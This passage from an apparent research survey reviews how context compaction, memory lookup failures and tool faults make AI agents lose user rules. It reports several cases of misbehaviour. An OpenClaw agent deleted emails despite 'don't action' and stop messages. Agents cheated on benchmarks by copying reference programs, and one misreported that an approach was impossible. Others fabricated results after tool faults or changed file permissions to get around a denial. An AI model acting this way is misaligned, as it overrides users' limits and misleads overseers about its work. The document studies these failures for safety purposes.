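| 10th | 2.92 | 1.93 |
| 15th | 2.99 | 2.41 |
| 30th | 3.00 | 2.65 |

The formula overestimates the loss because it gives every rule and every model the same odds. Suppose instead, using invented figures, that half of the rules survive each compaction 97% of the time and the other half 42% of the time. Average retention is still about 69%, so the first compaction loses about 0.92 of three rules, as before. By the tenth, the weaker half is gone, but almost three quarters of the stronger half remains. The total loss is 1.89 rules, close to the measured 1.93. Losses slow down because the rules that remain are those the summarizer tends to keep.

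A rule that survives one compaction may also be more likely to survive the next, because it now appears in a short summary, perhaps under a heading for instructions, instead of in one message among hundreds. That would slow the loss further, although the study did not test it.

The mix of runs shifts the measured figures in the opposite direction. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged about 28 compactions per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 and Opus 4.6 about five. Few Opus runs reach a fifteenth compaction, so the later points on the curve come mostly from the models that lose the most rules. An operator can't predict the losses in a long session from a single compaction or from a curve that pools several models.

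Zahn and Chana (2026) argue in *Facts as First Class Objects* that summaries keep broad patterns and first discard exact values, edge cases and exceptions to general rules. If a user asked an assistant to clear out the newsletters but keep one, a summary would be more likely to lose the exception than the general instruction.

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors in the task itself will grow faster than linearly with the number of compactions, because a mistake in one summary distorts the next. Salle and colleagues found only limited support for this. GPT-5.3-Codex's scores declined from about eight compactions onward, but scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 showed no relationship to the number of compactions.

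### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

Salle and colleagues also studied 44 real coding sessions that included a compaction, taken from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions between people and agents. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated and that still applied, then checked whether the next summary kept each one. The summaries dropped 19% of them. A second judge, from another company, put the loss at 24.5%.

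How often summaries lost a constraint depended on its type. They dropped 6.2% of feature requirements, which describe what to build, but 35.9% of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone. The researchers suggest that a summarizer writes down what the agent needs to continue, and an agent can continue without knowing what it must not touch.

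This difference explains part of the gap between 81% and ConPACT's 17%. More than a third of the constraints in the real sessions were feature requirements. ConPACT has none, because it defines a standing instruction as one that could be removed without changing the main task. Retention in the real sessions was about 64% for process instructions and scope exclusions alone.

The summarizers differed too. The real sessions ran in Claude Code, while most of the ConPACT results come from small models or from methods that write no summary. GPT-5.4-mini with Pi's prompt did better in two of ConPACT's scenarios than Claude Code did in the real sessions. ConPACT also put each instruction in the first message, where retention was lowest. Its open-weight summarizers wrote only a few hundred tokens, while OpenClaw allows a summary of up to 16,000 characters.

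The two judges also applied different standards. ConPACT's judge required the summary to state the instruction, in any wording, while the judge for the real sessions accepted a summary that clearly implied the constraint. A constraint about the current task is also easier to imply than an unrelated request for metric units.

The email user's ban on deletion limits what the assistant may do, comes at the start, and isn't needed for the task to continue. These features lowered retention in both studies, so 81% is probably too high an estimate for such a rule, even with a strong summarizer. The 17% figure reflects small models and very short summaries more than current commercial assistants.

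### Summaries that add or change instructions

A summary can also contain rules that nobody gave. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) reports that, under a default prompt, about 7.4% of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 3.9% by gpt-oss-20b, both small models, contained a permission or restriction that the conversation history did not support. Prompting for a brief note lowered the rates to 4.3% and 2.2%. A false restriction might only annoy the user, but a false statement that the user has approved deletions would be worse than a missing rule. Measuring retention does not detect these errors because it only checks whether real instructions survive.

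Compaction can also change an agent's plans. Woolford and Suzuki examined a session in which a coding agent had settled on a solution in its reasoning, which Pi does not show to the summarizer. After the first compaction, the agent built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible. A test that checks only for the user's rules would miss this change.

### Why benchmarks miss the loss

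Chen found that earlier work on compaction focused on task accuracy or speed and did not check whether rules survived. Accuracy is a poor guide to rule loss in the tests developers use most. In these tests, the goal is fixed, no user intervenes, and the agent saves its work in files. After a compaction, it can reread those files and recover most of what it needs, so its score hardly changes. The rules against cheating aren't in any file, and breaking them need not lower the score, because an agent that copies the reference program could pass every test.

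Salle and colleagues rescored their runs to account for broken rules, giving zero to any run that broke one. They compared each run with the average for its task. The ordinary scores stayed within 0.07 of that average regardless of the number of compactions, but the adjusted scores fell from 0.03 below it in runs with no compaction to 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more.

Lost rules may not be the cause, because runs with more compactions are also longer, which gives an agent more chances to cheat, and Opus 4.6 usually broke a rule before its first compaction. Still, the adjusted scores show that benchmark scores can stay steady while the share of runs that break the rules goes up.

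## What an assistant does after a rule has been summarized away

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked her OpenClaw agent to check an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails. Willison (2026) quotes her posts about the episode and describes her screenshot of the conversation. One command was to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept issuing commands.

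Yue could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed its processes. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A conference speaker quoted in Ahmed (2026), *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, said the agent deleted "her entire inbox", but the command in the screenshot would have spared recent mail and anything on the list.

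### What is known about the cause

The compaction explanation is Yue's own. She wrote that the routine had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction. VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass* repeats this account and adds that she gave the instruction only in chat and never saved it to a file. Nobody has published evidence confirming her explanation. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile*, a review of the public record, found no session log, no full transcript of the prompts and no analysis by OpenClaw's developers.

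When another user suggested that Yue had also told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted every such instruction she could find in its files but might have missed one. An instruction left in those files would probably have survived compaction, so the agent could still have had it after losing the rule to wait. The agent later wrote that it had violated her instructions and would get approval in future. This doesn't show why it violated them, because a model can agree with a complaint without having any record of the original rule.

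Compaction is also unlikely to explain why the agent ignored the stop messages, since they were the newest text in the conversation. The harness may not have recognized them as commands. According to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after Yue's post, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that abort a run. The current documentation also lists "stop don't do anything". The release notes don't mention Yue, but they are the closest thing to a public response from the developers.

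The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, attributes the deletions to an agent that ignored a safety rule. If Yue is right, the agent could not have ignored the rule, because it was no longer in the request.

### A simulated inbox

Wang and colleagues built a test modelled on the incident. They gave gpt-oss-120b a mailbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and asked it to review the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. The model had a working delete tool, and the software did not require approval to use it. Whenever the model stopped calling tools, a scripted user told it to keep going. The harness compacted the history once, when it passed 100,000 tokens, using the Pi prompt that OpenClaw also uses.

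The team ran this up to the compaction 20 times. They continued each run from its summary in five separate sessions, for a total of 100, using a different phrase in each of the five, such as "Continue." or "Go on." They then repeated the 100 sessions with the rule restated in the first message after the summary. None of the scripted messages included approval for a deletion.

The model deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted at least one email in 30 of the 100 sessions, or in 13 of 100 when the user restated the rule. The summary had kept the rule in 25 sessions and dropped it in 75. Of the 30 sessions with deletions, 28 were among those 75, which gives these deletion rates:

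rule dropped: 28 ÷ 75 = 37%

rule kept: 2 ÷ 25 = 8%

The overall rate therefore depends heavily on the summarizer. In the real coding sessions that Salle and colleagues studied, summaries dropped about 37% of the instructions to leave something alone. If the inbox summaries had dropped the rule only that often, the same two rates would give deletions in about 19% of sessions instead of 30%.

These figures rest on fewer independent cases than they seem to. Five sessions share each summary, so the 25 sessions with the rule come from only five summaries, and the "0 of 100" before compaction describes 20 distinct runs. The sessions after compaction also cover a later stage of the job, when the model may have been more likely to delete regardless of the rule. The comparison with the restated rule avoids this problem because both sets of sessions start from the same summaries and mailbox. Restating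 the rule prevented more than half of the violations.

In one of the 13 cases it did not prevent, the model wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, the model asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails.

The summary may have changed the task as well as dropped the rule. In a session that Wang and colleagues show in detail, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails. In the next message, the user told the agent to continue, and it deleted ten emails. After such a summary, "Keep going" can look like permission to delete, and a reminder to wait conflicts with a task description that calls for deletion.

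### Violations across seven models

The inbox test used one model and one rule, while Chen's experiment used seven models and nine rules. Each model did each of the nine tasks three times in each of seven conditions, including a visible rule, no rule and a compacted history, for a total of 1,323 runs. A program checked the model's final tool call for the forbidden effect, such as an email recipient outside the company. Chen's software never carried out the calls.

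No model broke a visible rule. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs, but the rate varied widely between them.

| Model | Violation rate with no rule stated (%) | Violation rate after compaction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 59 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 41 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 4 |
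| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 |
| All seven | 47 | 30 |

For five of the models, Chen had a language model judge whether the rule was still in the shortened history. The violation rate was zero in the 90 runs where the rule survived and 38% in the 315 where it didn't. In two thirds of these runs, Chen had added hostile content, which can make the loss worse. A panel of three judges reviewed 81 runs and found similar rates, 0% and 40%, but one judge called every rule lost, so that judge's votes didn't help distinguish lost rules from surviving ones.

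A simpler check, which searched for keywords from the rule, covered all seven models. By this check, the violation rate was 1% when the rule survived summarization and 43% when it was missing. The 43% is close to the 47% in runs where nobody had stated a rule, so on average an assistant whose rule has been summarized away acts much like one that never had it.

After compaction, DeepSeek and Kimi each took the forbidden action in 16 of 27 runs, compared with 10 for DeepSeek and 13 for Kimi when there was no rule. Chen suggests that a summary can make the forbidden action look like an ordinary unfinished task. For example, it might list "send the contract to the outside lawyer" as the next step and omit the ban on external email. The rewritten task in the simulated inbox fits this explanation. But differences of six and three runs could be chance, and the other five models all did better after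 compaction than with no rule.

### Organizational rules and trained norms

Violations rose by an average of 50 percentage points for organizational rules and 6 for general safety norms, but the increase varied between tasks. Among the organizational rules, it was largest for a rule that emails must be in English (67 points) and the ban on external email (62). It was 43 points for both the $100 spending limit and a rule about where to send status reports, and 33 for a rule that confined database work to one region. Among the safety norms, violations rose by 14 points for destroying a production database and 10 for reading a secret key, but did not rise for disclosing a social security number or switching off audit logs.

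Training probably explains most of this gap, because models often follow the safety norms without being told to. The small rise for those norms therefore isn't evidence that summaries preserve them better. A summary could drop both kinds of rule equally often, and only the loss of the organizational rules would show up in the assistant's behaviour. Developers who test compaction only with safety norms could easily conclude that it is harmless.

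### The model that writes the summary

GLM-5.1 broke no rules after compaction in the main experiment. To test whether this was because it is unusually careful, Chen had one model write the summary and another act on it. The test covered three models and the five organizational rules, with 15 runs for each pairing. The table gives the percentage of runs that broke the rule.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
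|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

When GLM worked from a summary written by DeepSeek or Claude, it broke the rule in more than half of its runs. GLM's good record came largely from its own summaries, which also helped the other two models follow the rule.

Chen concludes that violations depend on which model writes the summary, not on which model acts as the agent. The summarizer's effect is well supported. Across all three agents, violations occurred in 60% of runs with DeepSeek's summaries, 53% with Claude's and 9% with GLM's. But the agent mattered too. Given DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule in 14 of 15 runs and Claude in five. Averaged over the three summarizers, the agents' violation rates were 56% for DeepSeek, 38% for GLM and 29% for Claude.

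An operator who changes only the model that writes summaries can therefore change how often the assistant breaks rules. The surrounding software also affects how often this happens. In Chen's tests, GLM broke the rule in 14 of 20 runs with LangMem, a memory library from LangChain. DeepSeek broke it in 19 of 20 runs with LangMem and 13 of 20 with a summarizing memory built in LangGraph, LangChain's framework for agent workflows.

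### Is the missing rule the cause?

Summaries that keep a rule may differ in other ways from summaries that lose it, so a correlation between keeping the rule and following it does not show that losing the rule causes violations. Tests that change only the rule provide better evidence. In one, Chen's GLM test, restoring the rule to the summary ended the violations. In the main experiment, a harness that reinserted the rule after each compaction reduced violations to zero for all seven models, over 189 runs.

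Compaction caused extra violations only when the rule was outside the protected system message, which supports the same conclusion. This comparison is harder to interpret, because models also learn to give system messages more authority, and that alone might have prevented some violations.

Context length is a poor alternative explanation for the violations. Chen's GLM test counts against it for histories of 5,900 tokens. In the simulated inbox, violations began just after the request had shrunk from 100,000 tokens to a short summary, when any harm from length should have eased.

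The size of the effect is harder to estimate. The rate for each model in the main experiment comes from only 27 runs. Chen repeated the experiment with five of the models and twice as many runs for each, and found a rise of 37 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 43. In further tests, the rise was 42 points in Chinese and 22 in Spanish. More runs reduce the noise, but all the runs reuse a small set of scenarios, each ending in a request that invites the violation, so they provide little evidence of how often a real user would make such a request.

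Chen also tightened the summary limit from 300 words to 15. The share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Many commercial summaries are longer than 300 words, which suggests that the 30% figure is too high for a single compaction in those products.

On the other hand, the histories were short too. Reducing 5,900 tokens to 300 words (roughly 400 tokens) shrinks the text by a factor of about 15, while Wang and colleagues measured an average factor of 182 on histories of 100,000 tokens. Long sessions may also be compacted several times. In a separate test by Chen, the violation rate reached 78% after four compactions.

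Chen is the paper's only author, and nobody appears to have rerun the whole experiment, although the code and prompts are public. The simulated inbox offers some independent support. Its deletion rate was 37% when the summary dropped the rule, close to Chen's 38%, but the tests differ so much that the match is probably a coincidence. The results diverge more when the rule was present. Chen found no violations, while Wang and colleagues found them in 8% of sessions when the summary kept the rule and 13% when the user restated it. Chen's runs ended with a single action, whereas the inbox sessions could continue for hundreds of turns, with a chance to delete something at each one.

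Salle and colleagues provide the main evidence against lost rules as a general explanation for misbehaviour. Their agents had to rebuild a program without copying the original or using the internet. The agents began cheating before the first compaction, while the rules were still in the request, so losing the rules cannot be why they started. The researchers suggest that cheating may itself cause the rules to be lost, because an agent that is breaking a rule has little reason to include it in its summary.

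That reversal can't explain the results from the simulated inbox, where no agent had deleted anything when it wrote its summary, or from the tests in which Chen added the rule back to the same summary. The tasks probably account for the difference. Chen's agents gained nothing by breaking a rule, while copying the original program would have helped Salle's agents pass their tests. Losing a rule makes violations more likely in an agent that was following it, but some agents break rules they can still see. To measure how much compaction adds to cheating in that second case, researchers would need to restore the rules after every compaction in some of the long runs and compare the amount of cheating with that in the other runs.

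## Memories that are lost or not retrieved

Truncation and compaction remove text from the current conversation. A remark from an earlier session was never in that conversation, so the model receives it only if the harness saved it, retrieves it and adds it to the request.

### How a remark becomes a memory

Suppose a user tells a health assistant in March, while asking about travel vaccines, that penicillin gives them a rash. In October the user has a sinus infection and asks how often to take leftover amoxicillin. Amoxicillin is a type of penicillin, so the usual dosing advice could harm this user, and the assistant needs the note from March to warn them.

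The software first decides what to save, typically by having a model read the conversation and pick out lasting facts. According to *PersistBench* (2026), ChatGPT may do this at every turn and Claude may do it at the end of each session. Zannettou (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them on its own.

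The software then saves the note in a store and adds it to an index, which makes the store searchable. Many indexes use embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from a text so that passages about similar things get similar numbers. When the October question arrives, the harness computes its embedding, finds the notes with the closest embeddings, ranks them and inserts the top few, often about five, into the request. Some assistants skip the search and insert every memory, which is practical only while there are few memories.

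The table shows how the penicillin note could go missing at each step.

| What went wrong | Is the note in the store? | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| The software did not select the remark for saving | No | Nothing about allergies |
| The write to the store failed | No | Nothing about allergies |
| The index was out of date | Yes | Nothing about allergies |
| The search timed out, and the harness treated this as "no results" | Yes | Nothing about allergies |
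| The note ranked sixth, and the harness inserted five | Yes | Five other notes |
| An older note outranked it | Yes | "No known drug allergies" |
| The memories exceeded their space in the request | Yes | The notes that fit |

Assistants often fail to store facts that users mention in passing. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, built 100 simulated conversations in which the user mentioned facts such as an allergy or a medication among everyday requests. They prompted a small model to extract the lasting facts into a separate store. The store supplied the right fact in 51% of cases, and every miss was a fact the model had not extracted. Extraction can also weaken a fact. Garg, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MemFail*, give the example of "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" becoming "allergic to peanuts".

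A search index goes stale when the software updates it less often than the memory store. A user who mentions an allergy and opens a new chat ten minutes later may ask a question before the note is searchable. When a memory lookup times out, the code usually catches the error and returns an empty list, because the harness's developer considered memory optional and wanted the conversation to continue.

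An outdated note does more damage than an empty result because it gives the model a false statement to rely on. In the example, "No known drug allergies" might come from a form the user filled in when signing up. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) reports that memory systems typically don't distinguish when a fact was true from when the system learned it, and that some keep a user's misconception and drop the correction. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, reports that in June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a version of ChatGPT's memory that updates entries as time passes. This should leave fewer outdated notes, but it also allows software to rewrite a correct one.

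A memory that does reach the request can still disappear later in the session if the harness compacts the conversation.

### What an empty result means

In the first four rows of the table, the model receives the same input as it would for a user with no allergies. An empty result can mean that nothing is stored or that the lookup failed, and the input usually doesn't show which, because the harness passes on the result without indicating whether the search worked. Many harnesses insert nothing when the result is empty, so the request contains no sign that a search took place.

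A search that runs without error can mislead in the same way. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* points out that embedding searches rarely report how much relevant material they missed, "so an agent cannot know what it did not see".

The model could answer the amoxicillin question by giving the dose, asking about allergies first, or saying it has no allergies on record. The last reply would be accurate about the request the model received but wrong about the memory store. It would also be the most dangerous, because a user who remembers mentioning the rash might conclude that the assistant had checked.

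Testing the assistant beforehand may not reveal this problem. The question "What am I allergic to?" closely resembles the stored note, so the search is likely to find it. But the search can miss the note when the user asks about a medicine without mentioning allergies.

### ChatGPT's missing memories

On 6 November 2025, OpenAI announced that it was investigating "missing ChatGPT memories". IsDown, a site that tracks outages, copied the notice in *Issues with ChatGPT Memory* (2025), which labels the incident "Minor" and includes a second, nearly identical update posted two and a half hours later.

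In later updates, OpenAI reported a partial recovery for some affected users. It warned that people who had created memories during the incident "may still see gaps", and said it was still restoring memories from before the incident. It then announced it had found the root cause and was rolling out a fix. In its final update, OpenAI said all affected services "have now fully recovered".

The updates don't give the cause or the number of people who lost memories. They also don't mention a warning inside ChatGPT or include advice to check facts that users had relied on it to remember. OpenAI was able to restore the older memories, so they had probably become unreachable or OpenAI had backups. The gaps in newer entries suggest that some writes also failed. During the incident, a user who didn't read the status page could have received ordinary-looking answers that didn't use anything they had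 saved.

A later incident affected chat histories, which are separate from saved memories. *ChatGPT Chats Went Missing in an Outage* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that users' histories went blank on 1 December 2026, in the fourth incident involving ChatGPT conversations in 29 hours. *ChatGPT problems on 2 December 2026* (IsAIDownNow, 2026) lists what appears to be the same incident as lasting 76 minutes. It gives OpenAI's title for the incident as "Elevated errors with ChatGPT conversations", which does not indicate that old chats might be missing.

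### Storage failures and retrieval failures

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the assistant failed to store a fact or failed to find it. In *MemAudit* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), agents helped 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden traits and experiences that could come up along the way. Agents with no memory still completed nearly every task, so success was weak evidence that memory worked. The researchers therefore examined the memories directly, reading first the entire store and then only the top five search results. From the full store, they could reconstruct the users' details with an average score of about 0.6 out of 1. The score was lower with the search results, so some facts were never stored in usable form and others were stored but hard to find.

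Li, Du and colleagues (2026) isolated the search step in *Keep It InMind*. Each of their 125 tasks pairs a personal fact with a question whose answer should depend on it, though the two look unrelated. For example, a user with a tree-nut allergy asks for a macaron recipe, and macarons contain almond flour. The team put each fact into a long series of conversations, continued for another 38 sessions, and then asked both a direct question ("What am I allergic to?") and the indirect one. As a control, they also gave the model the fact along with the indirect question.

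In the control, GPT-5-mini took the fact into account in 84% of its answers, but when it relied on any of six memory systems, it did so in at most 14.4%. The systems had stored the facts, since they answered 76% to 100% of the direct questions. In one configuration, A-Mem answered every direct question, but its search retrieved the needed fact for only 12% of the indirect ones.

These tasks are deliberately hard for a search. The team discarded 700 of its 1,000 candidate tasks because the fact and the question were too similar, so 14.4% is not an estimate for everyday questions. A search would probably link amoxicillin to penicillin more easily than macarons to tree nuts. The link would be weaker if the user had asked only what to take for a sinus infection.

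Garg and colleagues tested four memory systems and had a model trace each error to storage, summarization, retrieval or reasoning. Outright storage failures were rare except in Mem0, which missed details in long entries. Summaries often lost conditions, such as someone doing something only in certain circumstances. Storing conversations word for word prevented that loss but made scattered facts harder to retrieve. Giving the memory systems a stronger model helped little.

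In some other benchmarks, retrieval appears to be a minor problem. *MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 300 questions about users' histories. The evidence was out of reach for 7% of them, and for another 73% it was within reach but the answer was still wrong. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) attributes 61–62% of the errors in three memory systems to what happened after the right memory was retrieved. By contrast, *Mem2ActBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can fill in the details of a task from memory, found that failed retrieval was the largest category of error even in strong systems.

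The researchers disagree partly because they define retrieval differently. Long and colleagues counted evidence as reachable if a simple search found the session that contained it, even if the text given to the answering model did not include the exact fact. When they supplied the fact, all 13 systems they tested answered more than 80% of the previously failed questions correctly. In many of those failures, the relevant sentence may therefore never have reached the model, even though a search could find the right session. Li and colleagues checked the model's input, which is the better measure for a silent fault.

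### Whether assistants admit the gap

Zhu and colleagues found the most reassuring behaviour in assistants that run on a user's own device and save space by discarding parts of the model's internal record of the conversation. A 7-billion-parameter model recalled the planted facts 97% of the time with the full record and 0–1% of the time with a fifth of it. In 196 of 198 failures, it asked the user to supply the missing fact, and it never invented a different drug or contact. The model was in much the same position as after a failed lookup, although no lookup failed in this test.

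The test asked directly for the missing fact, which made the gap easy to notice. The gap would be harder to notice if the question were about a dose, because a model can answer that completely without knowing about an allergy.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result in *MedMemoryBench*, where the questions more often required medical reasoning. They simulated a year of consultations for 20 patients with chronic diseases, then tested GPT-5.1 with twelve memory methods on 1,939 questions about the patients. Depending on the method, 60% to 92% of the wrong answers were confident; in the rest, the model said it lacked the information. These figures include errors made when the model had received the right memory, so they don't measure how often a model gives a confident wrong answer after a failed search.

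An assistant that readily admits ignorance may also do so when it has the answer. When Long and colleagues asked about facts that users had never mentioned, Mem0 correctly declined to answer 99.3% of the time. When they asked questions with a false premise that the stored memories contradicted, Mem0 corrected the premise in 14.6% of cases and declined to answer in 82.5%. Declining is safer than inventing an answer, but an assistant's statement that it has no record is weak evidence that no record exists.

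Garg and colleagues found a different error when they asked about a person who was not in the memory store. The model sometimes replied that it didn't remember the person, then answered using someone else's habits. This happened more often when the harness inserted more memories. In a household that shares one assistant, the assistant could make the same error with allergies, applying one person's to another.

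### Effects on safety-relevant answers

There is little direct evidence on how failed lookups affect safety. The memory systems in these benchmarks were working as designed. None of the researchers made a search time out or return a false "no results" and then compared the safety of the answers. The patients and users were simulated, and the scores measure whether an answer was correct, not whether it would have harmed anyone.

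The macaron benchmark comes closest, because many of its tasks concern allergies, drug interactions or household hazards. Its comparison between 84% and 14.4% uses the same model and questions, which shows that the missing fact, and not a lack of medical or practical knowledge, caused most of the failures. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a simpler test, in which four models needed a stored result to complete a step. They succeeded 11.3% of the time without the result and every time once the researchers restored it. Adding an irrelevant value of the same length didn't help, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement.

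Wang, Xu and colleagues included facts such as drug allergies and contraindications as traps. With the memory system Letta, 53% of answers to open-ended questions that depended on such personal constraints were correct, compared with 19% to 44% with the other methods. The researchers attribute much of Letta's advantage to keeping a small set of key facts in the system prompt, where they are available without a search. When the team added about 200 unrelated consultations per patient, such as questions about a parent's blood pressure, Letta's score fell to 50% and the others' to between 10% and 32%. A patient who uses such an assistant for the whole family could therefore get less safe advice about their own medicines, even though nothing has been deleted.

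## Tool timeouts, errors and partial results

A harness sends requests to other software to look up memories, search a mailbox, query a database or send a message. Some of these requests change things outside the conversation, so a failure can have consequences there as well as leaving gaps in what the model receives.

### From request to result

Suppose a user asks the email assistant to forward a contract to a colleague. The model writes a tool call, which names the tool and gives its arguments (the message and the recipient). The harness checks the call against the tool's definition and sends a request to the mail service. The service forwards the message and returns a response, usually a status code and some data. The harness adds that response as text to its next request to the model.

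A fault can occur at any of these steps. The service may be overloaded, the assistant's login may have expired, or the connection may drop before the response arrives. The table shows how five common faults can look to the model. The timeout message comes from *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a test suite for tool use, and the empty result and garbled value come from *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026).

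| Fault | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Timeout | An error: "Tool execution timed out" |
| Denied permission | An error refusing access |
| Empty result | Status "ok", no data, and the message "Query executed, no rows returned" |
| Truncated result | Status "ok" and only some of the rows |
| Corrupted value | Status "ok" and a wrong value, which may be nonsense such as "#Zx!!" or a believable number |

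*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) distinguishes faults by whether the model gets an error. A loud fault returns an explicit error, as the timeout and the denial do, while a quiet fault returns a plausible result that is wrong or incomplete. A loud fault can still be hidden from the user if the model answers as though nothing had gone wrong. A harness that replaces a timeout with an empty list, as many do for memory lookups, turns a loud fault into a quiet one.

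### Actions that may already have happened

If a search times out, the assistant can safely run it again. But when a message, payment or booking times out, the model receives the same error whether the request never reached the service or the service carried it out and only the response was lost.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, express the problem formally. If *r* is the response, *S* the state of the world before the call and *S′* the state after it, a tool is atomic when

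*r* ≡ (*S* → *S′*)

Agent software generally assumes that a tool's response matches the change that took place. This assumption fails when a call times out after the service has acted, or when a batch job reports success after finishing only some of its items.

Researchers tested what happens when an agent retries apparently failed calls without checking whether they had worked. They gave Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model, instructions to do this and ran it on two simulated office tasks, 25 times each at three fault levels. In the first task, it had to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. It repeated an action in 20% of runs when 5% of calls timed out, 44% when 20% did, and 72% when 35% did. In the second task, recording an invoice, the figures were 32%, 52% and 76%. Other faults also became more common at each level.

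A test that checks only the final result can miss repeated writes. At the highest fault level, the agent repeated a write in 76% of runs, but the invoice records ended up correct in 96%. The prompt required blind retries, so these figures don't measure how often an assistant would choose to retry blindly.

When the harness checked whether the action had already happened before allowing a retry, repeats at the highest fault level fell to 20% on both tasks. The harness also attached an idempotency key, a label shared by every attempt at the same action, so services that support such keys can ignore duplicates. The check can fail because a change can take time to become visible. An assistant that looks in the Sent folder too soon may conclude that the message was never sent.

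Retrying every call is worse. Dip and colleagues tested a harness that sent each call twice to guard against faulty results, and it repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per run.

The harm from repeating a call depends on the action. Deleting a particular email twice has the same effect as deleting it once, but forwarding a contract twice sends two copies, and repeating a command to delete the 50 oldest messages deletes 100. In Kraishan's tests, agents made the same call with the same arguments three or more times in a row in fewer than 2% of faulted trials, but that figure excludes calls repeated only once, which is enough to send a second email.

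### How often agents recover

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied what agents report after a fault. They built a test environment with real files, databases and a local web server, and wrote 30 tasks, each with a known answer and an alternative way to reach it. They then deliberately caused nine kinds of fault, a method called fault injection. Four agents completed 2,100 faulted runs.

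Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the known one and graded it as correct, an honest failure or a fabrication. An honest failure reports that the information is unavailable or gives no result. A fabrication states as fact a specific result that is wrong or that the assistant never obtained. A fabrication doesn't require intent to deceive.

| Agent | Fabrication (%) | Honest failure (%) | Correct (%) |
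|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9 | 55.2 | 18.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7 | 48.4 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5 | 26.9 | 67.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0 | 18.1 | 62.9 |
| All four | 17.3 | 37.1 | 45.6 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 found the right answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated answers more than three times as often. When Haiku didn't find the right answer, it was about as likely to state a wrong one as to admit failure. An operator who compared the two models only on correct answers would miss the difference in fabrication.

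Results also varied by fault.

| Fault | Fabrication (%) | Honest failure (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | 38.3 | 22.2 | 39.5 |
| Malformed output | 16.4 | 28.1 | 55.6 |
| Permission denied | 15.3 | 78.1 | 6.6 |
| Timeout | 14.7 | 25.3 | 60.0 |
| Network error | 13.9 | 27.8 | 58.3 |
| Login required | 13.2 | 53.4 | 33.3 |
| Command failed | 11.1 | 33.3 | 55.6 |
| Not found | 11.1 | 30.3 | 58.6 |
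| Database locked | 6.1 | 38.6 | 55.3 |

Agents fabricated information in 38.3% of the runs designed to return partial results, more than twice the rate for any other fault. The true rate may be higher, because in nearly a third of those runs the fault never occurred or left the data unchanged. Timeouts were easier to overcome because half of the retries succeeded. Permission denials were permanent, and agents rarely found another way to get the answer, but they usually reported that they couldn't get it.

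Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. In their analysis, fault type explained 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model explained 3.8%. These figures support their ranking, but most of the variance came from something else, presumably the task and chance.

The environment normally stopped agents from changing a file's permissions to get around a denial. Without this restriction, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers after a denial rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. The test counted this workaround as recovery, but in a company the denial might be deliberate, and changing the permissions would bypass a security control. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) uses the opposite standard, passing an agent on its permission test only if the agent reports the denial and attempts no workaround.

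### Silent ingestion

One of the agents had to report the total revenue in a table, but the tool returned only half of the rows, with no error. The agent added them up and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The true total was $48,750. The sum was right for the rows the agent had, and the user could not tell from the reply that $16,750 was missing.

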